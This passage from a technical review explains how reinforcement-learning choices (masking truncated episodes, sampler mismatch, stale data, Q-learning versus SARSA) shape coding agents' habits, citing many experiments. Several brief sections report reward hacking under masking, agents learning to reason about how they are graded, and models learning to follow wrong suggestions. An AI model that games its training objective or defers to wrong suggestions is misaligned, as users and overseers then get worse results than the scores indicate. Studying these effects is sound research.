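An update changes how the agent acts but not which tasks it receives, so ω averages exactly 1 on each task and only the covariance within tasks counts. If an agent writes more tests on tasks that are easy anyway, test-writing will be correlated with success across the training set, but this correlation won't make the habit spread. For the habit to spread, it has to be more common in the attempts that training reinforces than in other attempts at the same task. Chen and colleagues compared test-writing on solved and unsolved issues, which mixes different tasks, so their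 comparison can't show whether training would strengthen the habit.

Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on a policy small enough for exact calculation, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. A hidden quality determined how likely each action was to earn a reward. They gave some actions a trait that correlated with this quality but did not affect the reward, then ran 2,000 GRPO updates. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation reproduced both curves.

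They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training condition. To measure how much the model relied on suggestions, they asked it 512 questions, once with each of two different wrong suggestions, and checked whether its answer changed with the suggestion.

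When the training suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, the wrong suggestions had almost no effect at the end of training. When they were right half the time, one of three runs ended up following almost every wrong suggestion, and two of three did at both 75% and 90%. A model trained without suggestions answered 99% of the questions correctly, so it could do the arithmetic. The equation's estimate of the change, averaged over the three runs, was within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition.

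In this experiment, the habit of following suggestions probably helped during training. With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time, so a model that can't yet do the arithmetic gains by following suggestions that are right 75% of the time. The habit suited the accuracy of the suggestions in training and failed when the suggestions were always wrong. An allowance for failure could likewise suit the agent's reliability in training and go wrong when that reliability changes. Runs with the same reward and the same accuracy of suggestions also ended with opposite habits, so knowing what the objective favours was not enough to predict what the model learned.

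The third test followed patterns of activity inside a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, over 20 GRPO updates on arithmetic word problems. The researchers chose 15 patterns by their correlation with reward before training. Patterns with a positive correlation generally became stronger, and those with a negative correlation generally became weaker. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that. The equation's estimates for each update had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes. The researchers trained only the layers above the one they measured, to keep the scoring of the patterns constant. They say this restriction may be impractical in ordinary training.

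The equation is an identity that holds for any update, so these close matches show only that researchers can estimate its terms accurately from samples of a model's output. They don't show that anyone can predict which habits a training run will produce, because calculating ω requires the updated model. Soubki and colleagues also say that the equation accounts for changes after the fact and doesn't forecast them.

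Other researchers are trying to explain the changes as well as record them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers report verifying it across several training pipelines.

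*Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a toy model to study when a general habit beats many specialised skills. The general habit is reasoning about how the work will be graded, while each specialised skill suits a single training environment. In the model, practice in one environment carries over to similar ones. If the general habit gives better results on average and carries over at least as well as the specialised skills, training on more varied environments makes it more likely to win. The post presents this as an untested hypothesis and calls several of the model's assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that improving the specialised skills does nothing for an agent that reasons about grading.

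The same reasoning could apply to an agent that judges its own reliability before it invests. That habit is useful in any environment where investments are only sometimes worthwhile, so varied training might favour it over a fixed rule such as "always write tests". But judging reliability takes skill, and an agent that does it badly gains nothing from it at first. Specialised rules, one for each recognisable kind of project, could earn just as much reward in training.

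## Which learning algorithms ignore the agent's own mistakes?

The policy gradient scores an action by what happened after it, including the agent's own mistakes. Some other reinforcement learning algorithms score an action by what would happen if the agent chose perfectly from then on, so they can teach the agent to take risks that it isn't reliable enough to take.

### Walking along a cliff

The standard textbook example is a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each move and 100 points for stepping onto a cliff cell, which also sends it back to the start. During training, it picks one of the four directions at random 10% of the time, which helps it discover better moves. Otherwise it makes the move it currently rates best. The share of random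 picks is the *exploration rate*.

The shortest route runs along the cliff edge and takes 13 moves, while a route along the top row takes 17. The agent moves at random 10% of the time, and a quarter of those moves go in the fatal direction, so each step next to the cliff carries a 2.5% risk of falling. The edge route has eleven such steps, including the first, when a move to the right leads over the cliff. The chance of falling on one pass is 1 − 0.975^11, or about one in four. Allowing for falls and restarts, the edge route loses roughly 47 points per episode and the top route roughly 20.

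Two classic algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning, learn different routes here. Both keep a table of Q(s, a), the estimated total reward after taking action a in situation s. When the action earns a reward r and leads to a new situation s′, each algorithm moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards a target:

SARSA: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

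In SARSA, a′ is the action the agent takes next, which may be random. Q-learning uses the highest value in the table for s′, whatever the agent does next.

On the edge, 2.5% of the next actions in SARSA's updates are fatal. They lower the average target by at least 2.5 points per cell, or about 25 points over the whole edge, so the four extra moves of the top route are worth making. Q-learning's agent falls just as often on the edge, but each fall lowers only the value of the downward move, which the maximum in the update then leaves out of the value of every earlier step. The online tutorial *Temporal Difference Learning* describes SARSA learning the route of about 17 steps and Q-learning the one of about 13. The shorter route is best for an agent that never slips, but Q-learning's own agent does slip, so it keeps falling off.

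Q-learning would make the same mistake in Case C, where the agent chooses between submitting a draft and working on it for ten more steps. Suppose each fatal error is a bad action that the agent picks by accident. Q-learning then values continuing at 0.8, although an agent with q = 0.95 succeeds only 47.9% of the time if it continues and 50% if it submits. In Case A, Q-learning would value both options at 1, so it would not favor writing the script.

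SARSA's caution fits the exploration rate used in training. If a developer turns off the random moves afterwards and doesn't retrain the agent, it still takes the top route, making four extra moves for protection it no longer needs. The edge route is better than the top route when the exploration rate is below about 1.5%. The textbook section *On-Policy Learning* gives SARSA's values for two first moves in a similar example. Going right is better at 20% exploration (9.27 against 7.90 for going up), but going up is better at 10% (13.95 against 13.04). Q-learning's values don't depend on the exploration rate.

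### When the executed action is not the chosen one

Whether an algorithm counts the agent's mistakes doesn't always depend on whether it is on-policy or off-policy. SARSA is *on-policy*, meaning that it evaluates the policy that generates the episodes, while Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning that it evaluates a different policy, the best one it can find. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) explained the difference between the two by saying that on-policy algorithms count the agent's mistakes and off-policy ones don't. Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this explanation fails when something comes between the agent's choice of action and its execution.

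The *modified-action Markov decision process* adds one function to the usual mathematical model of an agent in an environment. The function P(a | π, s) gives the probability that action a is executed in situation s when the policy is π. In the usual model, this equals π(a | s), the probability that the policy chooses a. The two can differ if, for instance, a robot has a damaged motor or a developer compresses a policy to fit cheaper hardware.

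In the usual model, three common training objectives all lead to an optimal policy. Langlois and Everitt prove that these objectives lead to different policies when the agent's actions are modified.

Direct reward maximisation, as in evolution strategies, compares whole policies by the reward they earn. Its solution is the best policy for the actual process, including every modification.

Q-learning uses the *Bellman optimality* objective, which defines the value of an action as its reward plus the value of the best next action. This definition doesn't include the function P, so the solution is the policy that would be best if every choice were carried out exactly as made. Q-learning converges to this solution as long as every action keeps occurring in every situation.

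Whether SARSA ignores modifications depends on how it chooses a′, the next action in its update. *Virtual SARSA* draws a′ from the policy, even if a different action is then executed, and it ignores modifications just as Q-learning does. *Empirical SARSA* uses the action that was executed. It accounts for modifications at later steps but not at the current one, and in some environments its equations have no solution. Both versions are on-policy, and they behave the same in cliff walking because the random moves there are part of the policy from which both draw a′.

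### Whisky and gold

Leike and colleagues designed a small test, Whisky-Gold, in which an agent can make itself less reliable. The agent crosses a grid to reach gold worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. On the way, it can drink whisky worth 5 points, after which it acts at random most of the time.

Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid. After the agent drinks, random actions replace 90% of its choices and tend to lead away from the gold. When a drunk agent chooses to go right, towards the gold, it moves right only 19% of the time and left 36% of the time. Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all of its training runs.

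| Algorithm | What it assumes will follow an action | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | Yes |
| Virtual SARSA | An action drawn from the policy | Yes |
| Empirical SARSA | The action executed next | No |
| Evolution strategy | Nothing; it scores the whole episode | No |

Q-learning treats the whisky as 5 free points because its value for being drunk assumes that the agent will walk straight to the gold. The error shrinks if the algorithm uses more steps from the real episode before it assumes perfect play. Leike and colleagues mention that Rainbow, an elaborate version of Q-learning, quickly learns to avoid the whisky when its target includes three steps of actual rewards instead of one. An outcome reward applied to a whole episode contains no assumed steps.

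What the training program records also matters. If it logs the action that the agent chose, a drunk agent's log shows "right" followed by a move to the left, as if the floor were slippery. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning and virtual SARSA would then avoid the whisky, because they learn how the environment responds to an action. This works only if the modification of the agent's action depends only on the situation and the policy's probabilities there.

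Langlois and Everitt tested the policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE only on a one-step problem with three actions, worth 1, 0 and −1. The environment tended to execute whichever actions the policy made unlikely. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst action, so the environment often executed the best one, and it earned an average reward of 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of SARSA always chose the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices between the best and middle actions and earned −0.54. The researchers leave a precise explanation to later work, but one cause is that the policy-gradient formula assumes the actions came from the same probabilities that training adjusts, and here they didn't.

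This flaw should not stop REINFORCE from learning that drinking the whisky lowers later reward. The agent is still sober when it decides to drink, so that action does come from its policy, and the reward for the rest of the episode reflects the stumbling that follows.

### Slips in the policy and faults in the environment

Most developers use policy gradients when they train language models with reinforcement learning. Value-based methods such as Q-learning are not a main component of language-model training, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025). One exception is *ShiQ* (2025), which derives a training method for language models from Bellman equations. Its objective also penalises drift from a reference model, so the results for plain Q-learning don't carry over directly.

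A language model's actions are the tokens (pieces of text) it samples. When an agent types the wrong file name, it has usually sampled the wrong tokens from its own distribution. Such a slip is part of the policy, so the policy gradient both penalizes earlier decisions for it and makes the slip itself less likely. The second effect can be much stronger.

Suppose the agent in Case C, with q = 0.95, continues half the time. One parameter sets the log-odds of continuing, and another sets the log-odds of a fatal slip at each of the ten extra steps. The gradient of the success probability is about −0.005 for the first parameter and −0.12 for the second, so training lowers the log-odds of slipping more than twenty times as fast as the log-odds of continuing. Continuing becomes the better choice once the slip rate has fallen from 5% to below 4.6%, and at that point the agent will still continue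 almost half the time.

Suppose instead that the agent never slips, but a faulty tool ruins the work at 5% of steps, whatever the agent types. The success probabilities are the same as before. Training can't lower the tool's fault rate, so it only pushes the agent weakly against continuing, and with enough training the agent learns to submit its draft. Q-learning would learn this too, because the fault is part of how the environment responds. An allowance for failure is therefore more likely to last if the failures come from outside the policy. Slips that training can't easily remove, such as a wrong choice that the model makes in every attempt, are an intermediate case.

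Slips and faults also cause each other. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) describes how a tool's incomplete or outdated output can lead to bad decisions later in an episode. Conversely, a malformed command can produce an error message that confuses the agent. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) reports that smaller models often respond to such errors by repeating invalid calls. Its method adds feedback on the error to failed attempts and has the current model try to recover. This raised the error recovery rate of Qwen3-8B by 5.7 percentage points and its overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%. With better recovery, fewer slips end in failure, so q rises even if the agent slips as often as before.

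*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) comes closer to an experiment on outside faults. The researchers made tools fail at random during training, with a message that the tool was unavailable. A 3-billion-parameter model tolerated low failure rates, but high rates made training slower and less stable. The final test had no tool failures, so it measured how well the agents had learned the task but could not show whether training with unreliable tools made them less willing to invest.

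### Different sampling settings

How often a model slips depends on how a developer samples from it. *Temperature*, T, controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If each step is a single choice between a right command at 95% and a fatal one at 5%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 cuts the fatal choice to about 1.5%. In Case C, continuing then succeeds 69% of the time instead of 48%. An agent that had learned at temperature 1 to submit its draft would be too cautious at 0.7, as SARSA's agent is when the random moves stop.

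Lower temperatures don't make every agent more reliable. If the model gives the wrong command a 60% probability, a temperature of 0.7 raises it to 64%.

Another common setting, *top-p*, keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. With top-p at 0.9, the fatal command in the example would never occur. Training under this setting would neither account for that mistake nor make it less likely, and the mistake could return if someone later used the model without top-p. This is the more dangerous mismatch, because the agent would have learned habits suited to a lower risk of mistakes than it now has.

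Training can also go wrong if the sampler discards unlikely tokens but the training formula uses the model's full distribution, because the executed actions then no longer come from the policy that training adjusts. This is an example of Langlois and Everitt's modified actions. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) shows that when penalties outweigh rewards across the sampled tokens, the mismatch shifts probability towards the discarded tokens. In the paper's runs, longer responses failed more often, which gave penalties more weight relative to rewards.

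They continued training a 9-billion-parameter model for ten steps with a truncated sampler, and its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems fell from 78.7% to 75.3%. When the training formula used the same truncated distribution as the sampler, accuracy rose to 84.2%, although part of the gain may be recovery from earlier uncorrected training. With this correction, training counts the mistakes of the truncated policy, which is the right objective only if the agent will also run with truncation. *Stale but Stable* (2026) more simply turns truncation off and samples at temperature 1. Wang and colleagues found 55 frameworks, reports and recipes that disclosed their sampling settings, and 7 of them trained with an uncorrected mismatch between the sampler and the training formula.

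A mismatch can also come from the model's input. *RTPO* (2026) points out that agents often act on a shortened or summarised history, while the training program computes probabilities from the full one. The resulting bias grows in later turns, as the omitted part gets longer.

### Episodes from an older policy

Generating episodes typically takes over 70% of training time, according to *Part II* (2025), a report on the training system ROLL Flash. To avoid waiting, many systems generate episodes and update the model in parallel. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) notes that the model then changes while an episode is under way, so some episodes come from an older version of the policy even if nobody deliberately reuses old ones.

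If the agent has improved in the meantime, these episodes overstate its risk of failing. Suppose the agent in Case C had q = 0.95 when it generated the episodes and has q = 0.97 now. Continuing succeeded 47.9% of the time in the old episodes but would succeed 59% of the time today. The old episodes therefore make submitting the draft look better, although the agent should now continue.

The usual correction, *importance weighting*, multiplies each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. Many systems apply this ratio token by token. If the current policy is as likely to continue as the old one was, the ratio for that decision is 1, and the decision's estimated advantage stays negative. *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem *advantage staleness* and proves that without a further correction, the value estimates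 remain those of the older policy.

A full correction also has to weight what happened after the decision. In the example, an old episode that survived all ten steps gets a weight of (0.97/0.95)^10, or about 1.23, which raises the estimate from 0.479 to the correct 0.59. But an agent's episode can contain thousands of tokens, and the product of so many ratios can become extremely large or small. Hu and colleagues therefore limit each ratio to a fixed range. This makes the estimates more stable, but they then describe a policy that generally matches neither the old nor the current one. Their method beat the best competing parallel method by 2.03 percentage points on mathematics with tools and by 2.77 on search tasks. It did worse on both when they removed the correction to the advantages. They did not measure whether the agents became more or less cautious.

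Stale data can also do far more damage than making an agent slightly too cautious. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps. Accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5% with fresh episodes, but fell to 0.2% when all the episodes came from the initial model and were used without correction. With importance weighting, accuracy reached 20.9%, and adding a second correction raised it to 32.0%.

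Plain Q-learning can use old episodes without such weights because its target doesn't depend on what the old policy did next. For the same reason, it ignores the agent's own mistakes. The policy gradient needs the weights, but parallel systems may no longer have the old policy's probabilities, as *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) warns.

Even exact weights correct only for changes in the policy, because they compare the probabilities of the agent's actions, not of the environment's responses. If a tool often crashed when the agent generated the old episodes but has since become reliable, the ratios stay at 1, and training on those episodes would still teach the agent to allow for the crashes.

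## What is lost when failed episodes are dropped or masked?

Importance weights can correct for episodes that an older policy generated, but not for episodes that developers leave out. Developers may train only on successes, skip tasks on which every attempt failed, or mask truncated episodes, with or without counting them in the group baseline. Training only on successes still reflects failures indirectly, because behavior that often fails appears less often in the training data. Masking truncated episodes removes more of the information about the agent's risk of failing, because the agent is no longer penalized for running out of budget.

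### Imitating successes

Suppose a developer collects episodes, discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the rest. Among the successful episodes that passed through situation s, the share in which the agent took action a is

π(a|s) × Q(s, a) / V(s).

Imitation therefore multiplies each action's probability by its relative success rate, the success probability after the action divided by the average success probability at that point. An action that fails more often than average becomes rarer, even though the training data contains no failures.

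In Case C, an agent with q = 0.95 succeeds 50% of the time if it submits its draft and 47.9% of the time if it continues working for ten more steps. If it chooses each option half the time, 51.1% of its successes come from submitting. At q = 0.99, 59.1% come from continuing. Imitating the successes therefore moves the agent towards the better option at both values of q, but only part of the way. To move it further, the developer has to generate new episodes and filter them again. This is rejection sampling, which Davis and Recht showed maximises approximately log p.

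Successful episodes also contain no fatal errors. If the errors at q = 0.95 are the agent's own mistakes, an agent that imitated the successful episodes perfectly would stop making them, and continuing would succeed 80% of the time. But it would still continue in only 48.9% of episodes, because it would copy that proportion from data generated by the less reliable agent. A second round with fresh episodes would raise the proportion to about 60%.

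The mismatch can last longer when a model imitates another model's successes. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) first trained a coding agent on episodes from two other models. They discarded every failure and the roughly 5% of successes that were longer than 80,000 tokens or 100 turns. Data like this reflects the teachers' failure rate rather than the student's. If a teacher with q = 0.99 had generated the episodes in Case C, a student with q = 0.95 would learn to continue more often than not, even though it should submit.

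There is a good case for leaving truncated episodes out of imitation training. The concern in *AgentOmnia* (2026) and other work on reinforcement learning is that dropping them removes a penalty, but imitation has no penalties. A model copies whatever its training data contains, so an unfinished episode teaches it the behaviour that failed to finish. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), about 35% of the episodes in the training data for research agents exceeded a limit of 32,768 tokens. Qwen3-4B did better when trained only on the complete episodes than when the data also included shortened versions of the others.

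### Copying lucky gambles

Some methods keep the failures and label every episode with its final score, or *return*. A model learns to predict the next action from the situation and the return, and the return is set to a high value when the model is used. If the reward is 0 or 1, setting the return to 1 gives the same formula as imitating successes. An action's failures therefore still lower its probability, though they may not if scores are graded.

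Suppose an agent can submit a report that always scores 0.6, or attempt a rewrite that has a 20% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0. Only rewrites ever score 1, so a model conditioned on that score will always attempt one, however often rewrites fail. It will average 0.2, a third of what it would get by submitting the report.

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) give an example in which a safe action always returns 1, while a gamble returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The data contains both actions equally often. A model conditioned on a return of 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, no matter how much data it has. They prove that this kind of training reliably reaches a target only if the environment appears to behave the same way in the episodes that reached the target as it does in the full data. The example fails this condition because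 the gamble always returns 1 in the selected episodes, but does so only half the time in the full data.

Their remedy, ESPER, groups episodes by features that don't depend on luck and labels each one with its group's average return. In a gambling test where the best possible average was 1, ESPER scored 1.0 and a return-conditioned model scored −0.02. For an agent, the condition separates its own slips from outside faults, because an imitator can avoid copying a slip but can't reproduce the luck of an episode in which the tools happened to work.

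### Tasks on which every attempt fails

If all eight attempts in a GRPO group fail, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^8, which is 92% at p = 0.01, 43% at p = 0.1 and 0.4% at p = 0.5. A group with one success has a strong effect, since the success scores about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4, but at p = 0.01 only about one group in thirteen has exactly one success.

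Skipping groups in which all attempts succeeded or all failed loses little, because their scores were zero anyway. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, replaces these groups to keep the amount of useful data steady. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds that keeping them can make training less stable, because they can still affect other terms in the update, such as one that encourages varied output.

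Removing a task before training is a bigger loss. He et al. removed problems that the starting model always failed, so the model could not return to them after it had improved. An agent that completes each step with probability q = 0.95 finishes a 90-step task about 1% of the time. If it spent 3 steps on a script that saved 30, it would succeed about 4% of the time. But if it writes the script in only one attempt in ten, there is a 90% chance that eight trial attempts will all fail. A developer who removes tasks that fail all eight would therefore discard most of the tasks on which the script quadruples the chance of success.

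Developers have a practical reason to avoid such tasks, because long attempts are expensive even when the agent learns nothing from them. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), an account of training a coding agent, reports limited improvement on two alternative sets of tasks, where all attempts at a task often failed. For the imitation stage, Song and colleagues kept only coding issues with a mixture of successes and failures, which raised the share of test issues solved from 54.2% to 57.8%. This comparison doesn't measure the value of hard tasks, however. Both versions of the training data contained only successful episodes, so neither included issues that the teachers always failed, and the gain must have come from removing the easy ones.

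### Why masking makes a long plan look better

Truncated episodes are failures of a different kind, because the agent ran out of budget before anyone could judge its answer. Let F be the probability of finishing within the budget and c the accuracy of the attempts that finish. If truncated attempts earn 0, the overall success probability is J = F × c, as He and colleagues point out. The gradient then has two parts:

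gradient of J = F × gradient of c + c × gradient of F.

One part rewards better answers and the other rewards finishing. For GRPO with large groups, masking changes only the part that rewards finishing, if we ignore the division by the standard deviation. The table shows the scores in a group of eight with two successes, three finished failures and three truncated attempts.

| Treatment of truncated attempts | Success | Finished failure | Truncated | Weight on finishing |
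|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised as failures | +1.7 | −0.6 | −0.6 | c |
| Masked and left out of the baseline | +1.2 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Masked but kept in the baseline | +1.7 | −0.6 | 0 | (1 − F) × c |

When developers mask truncated attempts and leave them out of the baseline, training maximises accuracy among the attempts that finish. An agent can then improve its objective by choosing plans it seldom completes, as long as the completed ones are accurate. Keeping the masked attempts in the baseline preserves some incentive to finish, but this incentive weakens as truncation becomes rarer. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) masked truncated attempts but kept them in the baseline when training agents to answer questions by searching the web. About 10–15% of its episodes reached a limit on tokens or turns before giving a valid answer. At that rate, the incentive to finish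 is only 10–15% as strong as it would be without masking.

The effect can reverse a decision about whether to do extra work early. Suppose the coding agent finishes within its budget 95% of the time without a test suite but only 60% of the time with one, and its finished work is correct 70% of the time without the suite and 90% with it. It then succeeds 66.5% of the time without the suite and 54% with it, so it should skip the tests. If it currently writes the suite half the time and truncated attempts count as failures, writing the suite has an advantage of −0.06. Masking the truncated attempts changes that advantage to +0.07 if they are left out of the baseline, or +0.04 if they are kept in it. Either kind of masking would train the agent to write the suite more often, even though doing so lowers its chance of success.

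Masking doesn't remove every penalty for taking extra steps early in an episode. If a fatal error during those steps ends the episode early, the agent still scores 0 and is penalized. But many mistakes don't end an episode at once. An agent that misreads an error message may repeat the same command until its budget runs out, and masking then excludes the failure from training even though it began as an ordinary mistake.

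### Why developers mask anyway

A truncated answer may have been on its way to being correct, and penalising it discourages every token it contains, including sound reasoning before the cut-off. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives this as the reason for masking in DAPO.

The training budget may also be much tighter than the one the model will have in use. Developers often begin with short limits because long responses make training slow and expensive. If the later limit is four times as long, a penalty for exceeding the short one teaches the model to allow for a risk it won't face. Masking avoids that, but then the model doesn't learn to allow for the later limit either.

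A softer alternative subtracts a penalty that grows as a response approaches the length limit. If the penalty rises steadily from 0 at 12,000 tokens to 1 at the limit of 16,000, a response of 14,000 tokens loses half a point. This gives the model a reason to finish before the cut-off. But it also lowers the score of a correct answer that finished in time, which a real risk of running out of tokens would not do.

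### Experiments on response length

The experiments on masking measured response length, accuracy and training stability. They did not count early investments, and length is a poor substitute because a long response may contain careful preparation or the same paragraph repeated many times. The experiments can still test whether masking weakens the incentive to finish.

The most direct test comes from He and colleagues, who trained a mathematics model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per response. At the start of training, this limit cut off roughly 40% of responses. Truncated responses counted as failures. Over the first 100 updates, overall accuracy rose while accuracy among finished responses fell sharply, so the early gain came from finishing more often.

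They then compared the three treatments in the table, starting each run from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and sampling 16 responses per problem. When they masked truncated responses and left them out of the baseline, accuracy among finished responses rose, but truncation became more common and overall accuracy fell. The formula predicts this, and the researchers call it a form of *reward hacking*, meaning that the model raised its training objective without doing the task better. When they kept the masked responses in the baseline, the results fell between those from leaving them out and those from full penalties.

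With a limit of 32,000 tokens at test time, all three models reached the same accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, so masking had not preserved any ability that the penalties removed. In the main training run, penalties at the short limit cut the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, with comparable accuracy at the longer limit. Responses grew again and accuracy rose when the researchers later raised the training limit, and they decided not to mask.

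Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, found that whether masking or penalizing overlong responses worked better depended on the length limit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in four stages and compared the two methods in each. At 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of responses were too long at first, masking clearly helped. The benefit was smaller at 16,000 and had nearly disappeared at 24,000. At 32,000, penalties worked better. The model scored 63.5% with penalties and 62.3% with masking on a 2025 mathematics competition, and 48.0% with penalties and 45.1% with masking on a set of programming problems.

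The researchers tested every model with a limit of 32,000 tokens, so the results fit the view that a penalty is more useful when the training limit matches the limit in use. But the model trained with penalties still scored higher on the programming problems, by 48.7% to 45.7%, when the researchers doubled the test limit. Learning to be concise may have helped it in general. The smaller gap in mathematics could be due to chance, since the researchers estimate a standard deviation of about 0.7 points for a similar test. Their result at 8,000 tokens conflicts with that of He and colleagues, who started from a different model and saw no benefit from masking.

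Masking doesn't always lead to longer responses. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, tested it on two versions of Qwen3-8B with limits of 8,000, 16,000 and 20,000 tokens. Compared with training with penalties, masking produced longer responses at the 20,000-token limit, with little benefit, but shorter responses at 8,000, where it clearly improved accuracy. This fits the formula, because masking removes the reward for finishing without adding a reward for length. If longer responses are less accurate even when they finish, training will still favour shorter ones.

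In the same study, masking also had a benefit that the formula doesn't predict. Without masking, a growing share of the overlong responses from instruction-tuned models were endless repetition, but with masking that share fell and stayed low. The researchers suggest that masking helped the model learn when a response is complete, because it was no longer penalised for unfinished reasoning. So at least in that setting, removing the penalty for reaching the length limit did not encourage the model to ramble.

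For coding models, *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that masking more of the truncated responses made output length grow faster and settle closer to the length limit. Masking 30% of the eligible responses affected the rate of growth about as much as masking all of them. With full masking, performance peaked sooner but then declined rapidly. The best final results came from masking only some truncated responses and excluding those that ended in repetition.

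### Coding agents that run out of budget

*DeepSWE* trained Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning alone and masked every episode that reached its limit on context, steps or time. Together AI gives two reasons. First, an agent may stumble on a correct patch without recognising it and then change other files at random, and rewarding that episode would reinforce the aimless changes too. Second, rewarding only deliberate submissions should encourage the agent to test its work until it is confident. In a comparison using Qwen3-14B, masking prevented or delayed a collapse in reward.

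The developers also say that masking discourages excessive thinking within each step. During a masked run, the average response became shorter while the number of steps rose. That may be an improvement, but one would also expect more steps if the agent were no longer penalised for reaching the step limit. The concern about accidental successes is a reason not to reward unsubmitted work, but a score of 0 would also achieve that. Masking also avoids penalising the agent for the useful work in such an episode. Together AI gives examples of the trained agent checking edge cases and running existing tests, but no count that could show whether masking made this more common.

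Song and colleagues got the opposite result when they tried the same masking on their own coding agent. The reward declined steadily until training collapsed. Their agent had first learned from other models' successes, and its tasks were harder. They think these differences explain the conflicting results, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this.

Giving every truncated episode a score of 0 also led to collapse. Early in training, about 20% of episodes ran out of budget, yet 24.3% of the patches from those episodes solved the issue when tested. In most of these cases, the agent had kept rechecking a working patch or had written tests too strict for the patch to pass. Testing used up the budget, so allowing for the risk of running out would have helped.

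They submitted whatever patch existed at the cut-off and gave it half the usual reward if it passed. At a success rate of 24.3%, a truncated episode would earn about 0.12 on average, compared with about 0.35 for all episodes at the start of training. Running out of budget therefore still reduced the reward, but a working patch now earned something. This resembles the version of Case C in which a program saves the draft and submits it if the agent fails. The agent learns to take more risks with finished work, which is appropriate only if the agent's users also accept patches it didn't submit.

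Training with this reward was stable, and the agent gradually took more turns, although it could see how many it had left. In the final tests, its episodes most often lasted 120 to 140 of the 150 turns allowed. A penalty for running out of turns doesn't necessarily make an agent stop early, because if extra checking raises the chance of success, the agent should use most of its budget and stop just before the end.

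*AgentOmnia* warns that masking may bias agents towards longer responses. It describes a compromise that discards truncated episodes if they pass basic checks, such as one for repeated tool calls, and penalises the rest. This spares agents that were making reasonable progress, even if their plan was too long for the budget, so it may still favour early work that the agent has no time to use.

### When masking removes most of the data

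Masking can also stop an agent from learning at all. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run that stalled after Verma turned on a recommended setting that masks truncated responses. Many of the model's responses were long for good reason and regularly reached the length limit, so the setting discarded most of the data. Too few attempts remained in each group to include both successes and failures, and the reward stopped improving. The cause was not visible in the training loss. Verma solved the problem by raising the limit so that good responses could finish.

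Suppose 70% of attempts are truncated because they run out of budget, and half of the others succeed. If truncated attempts count as failures, 27% of groups of eight contain no success and so teach the agent nothing. If the developer instead masks truncated attempts and leaves them out of the baseline, this share rises to 49%, because the finished attempts in a group must then include both a success and a failure. The additional groups lost include those in which every finished attempt succeeded and all the others ran out of budget, which were the clearest evidence that finishing mattered.

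### Faults that are not the agent's doing

Developers also leave out episodes that failed because of a fault in the training system. Song and colleagues masked episodes in which the software container for a task failed to start. This seems right, because the agent couldn't have prevented the failure and wouldn't run on the same training machines once deployed. *AgentOmnia* discards episodes affected by a wider range of faults, including temporary failures of outside services. A deployed agent may well encounter such failures, and the more calls it makes to those services, the more likely it is to encounter one.

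Suppose each step has a 0.5% chance of a service fault that ruins the coding agent's work. Faults would then ruin 22% of fifty-step episodes without a test suite and 33% of eighty-step episodes with one. If the developer discards every ruined episode, the training data will not reflect the 11 percentage points of risk that writing the test suite adds.

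## Does the training signal reach decisions made early in a long episode?

Even if developers keep every episode and count every failure, the estimated advantage of an early investment can be wrong because it is based on a limited number of final rewards. The estimate either includes the luck of everything that happened afterwards or depends on predictions that a critic made long before the outcome.

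### One score for the whole episode

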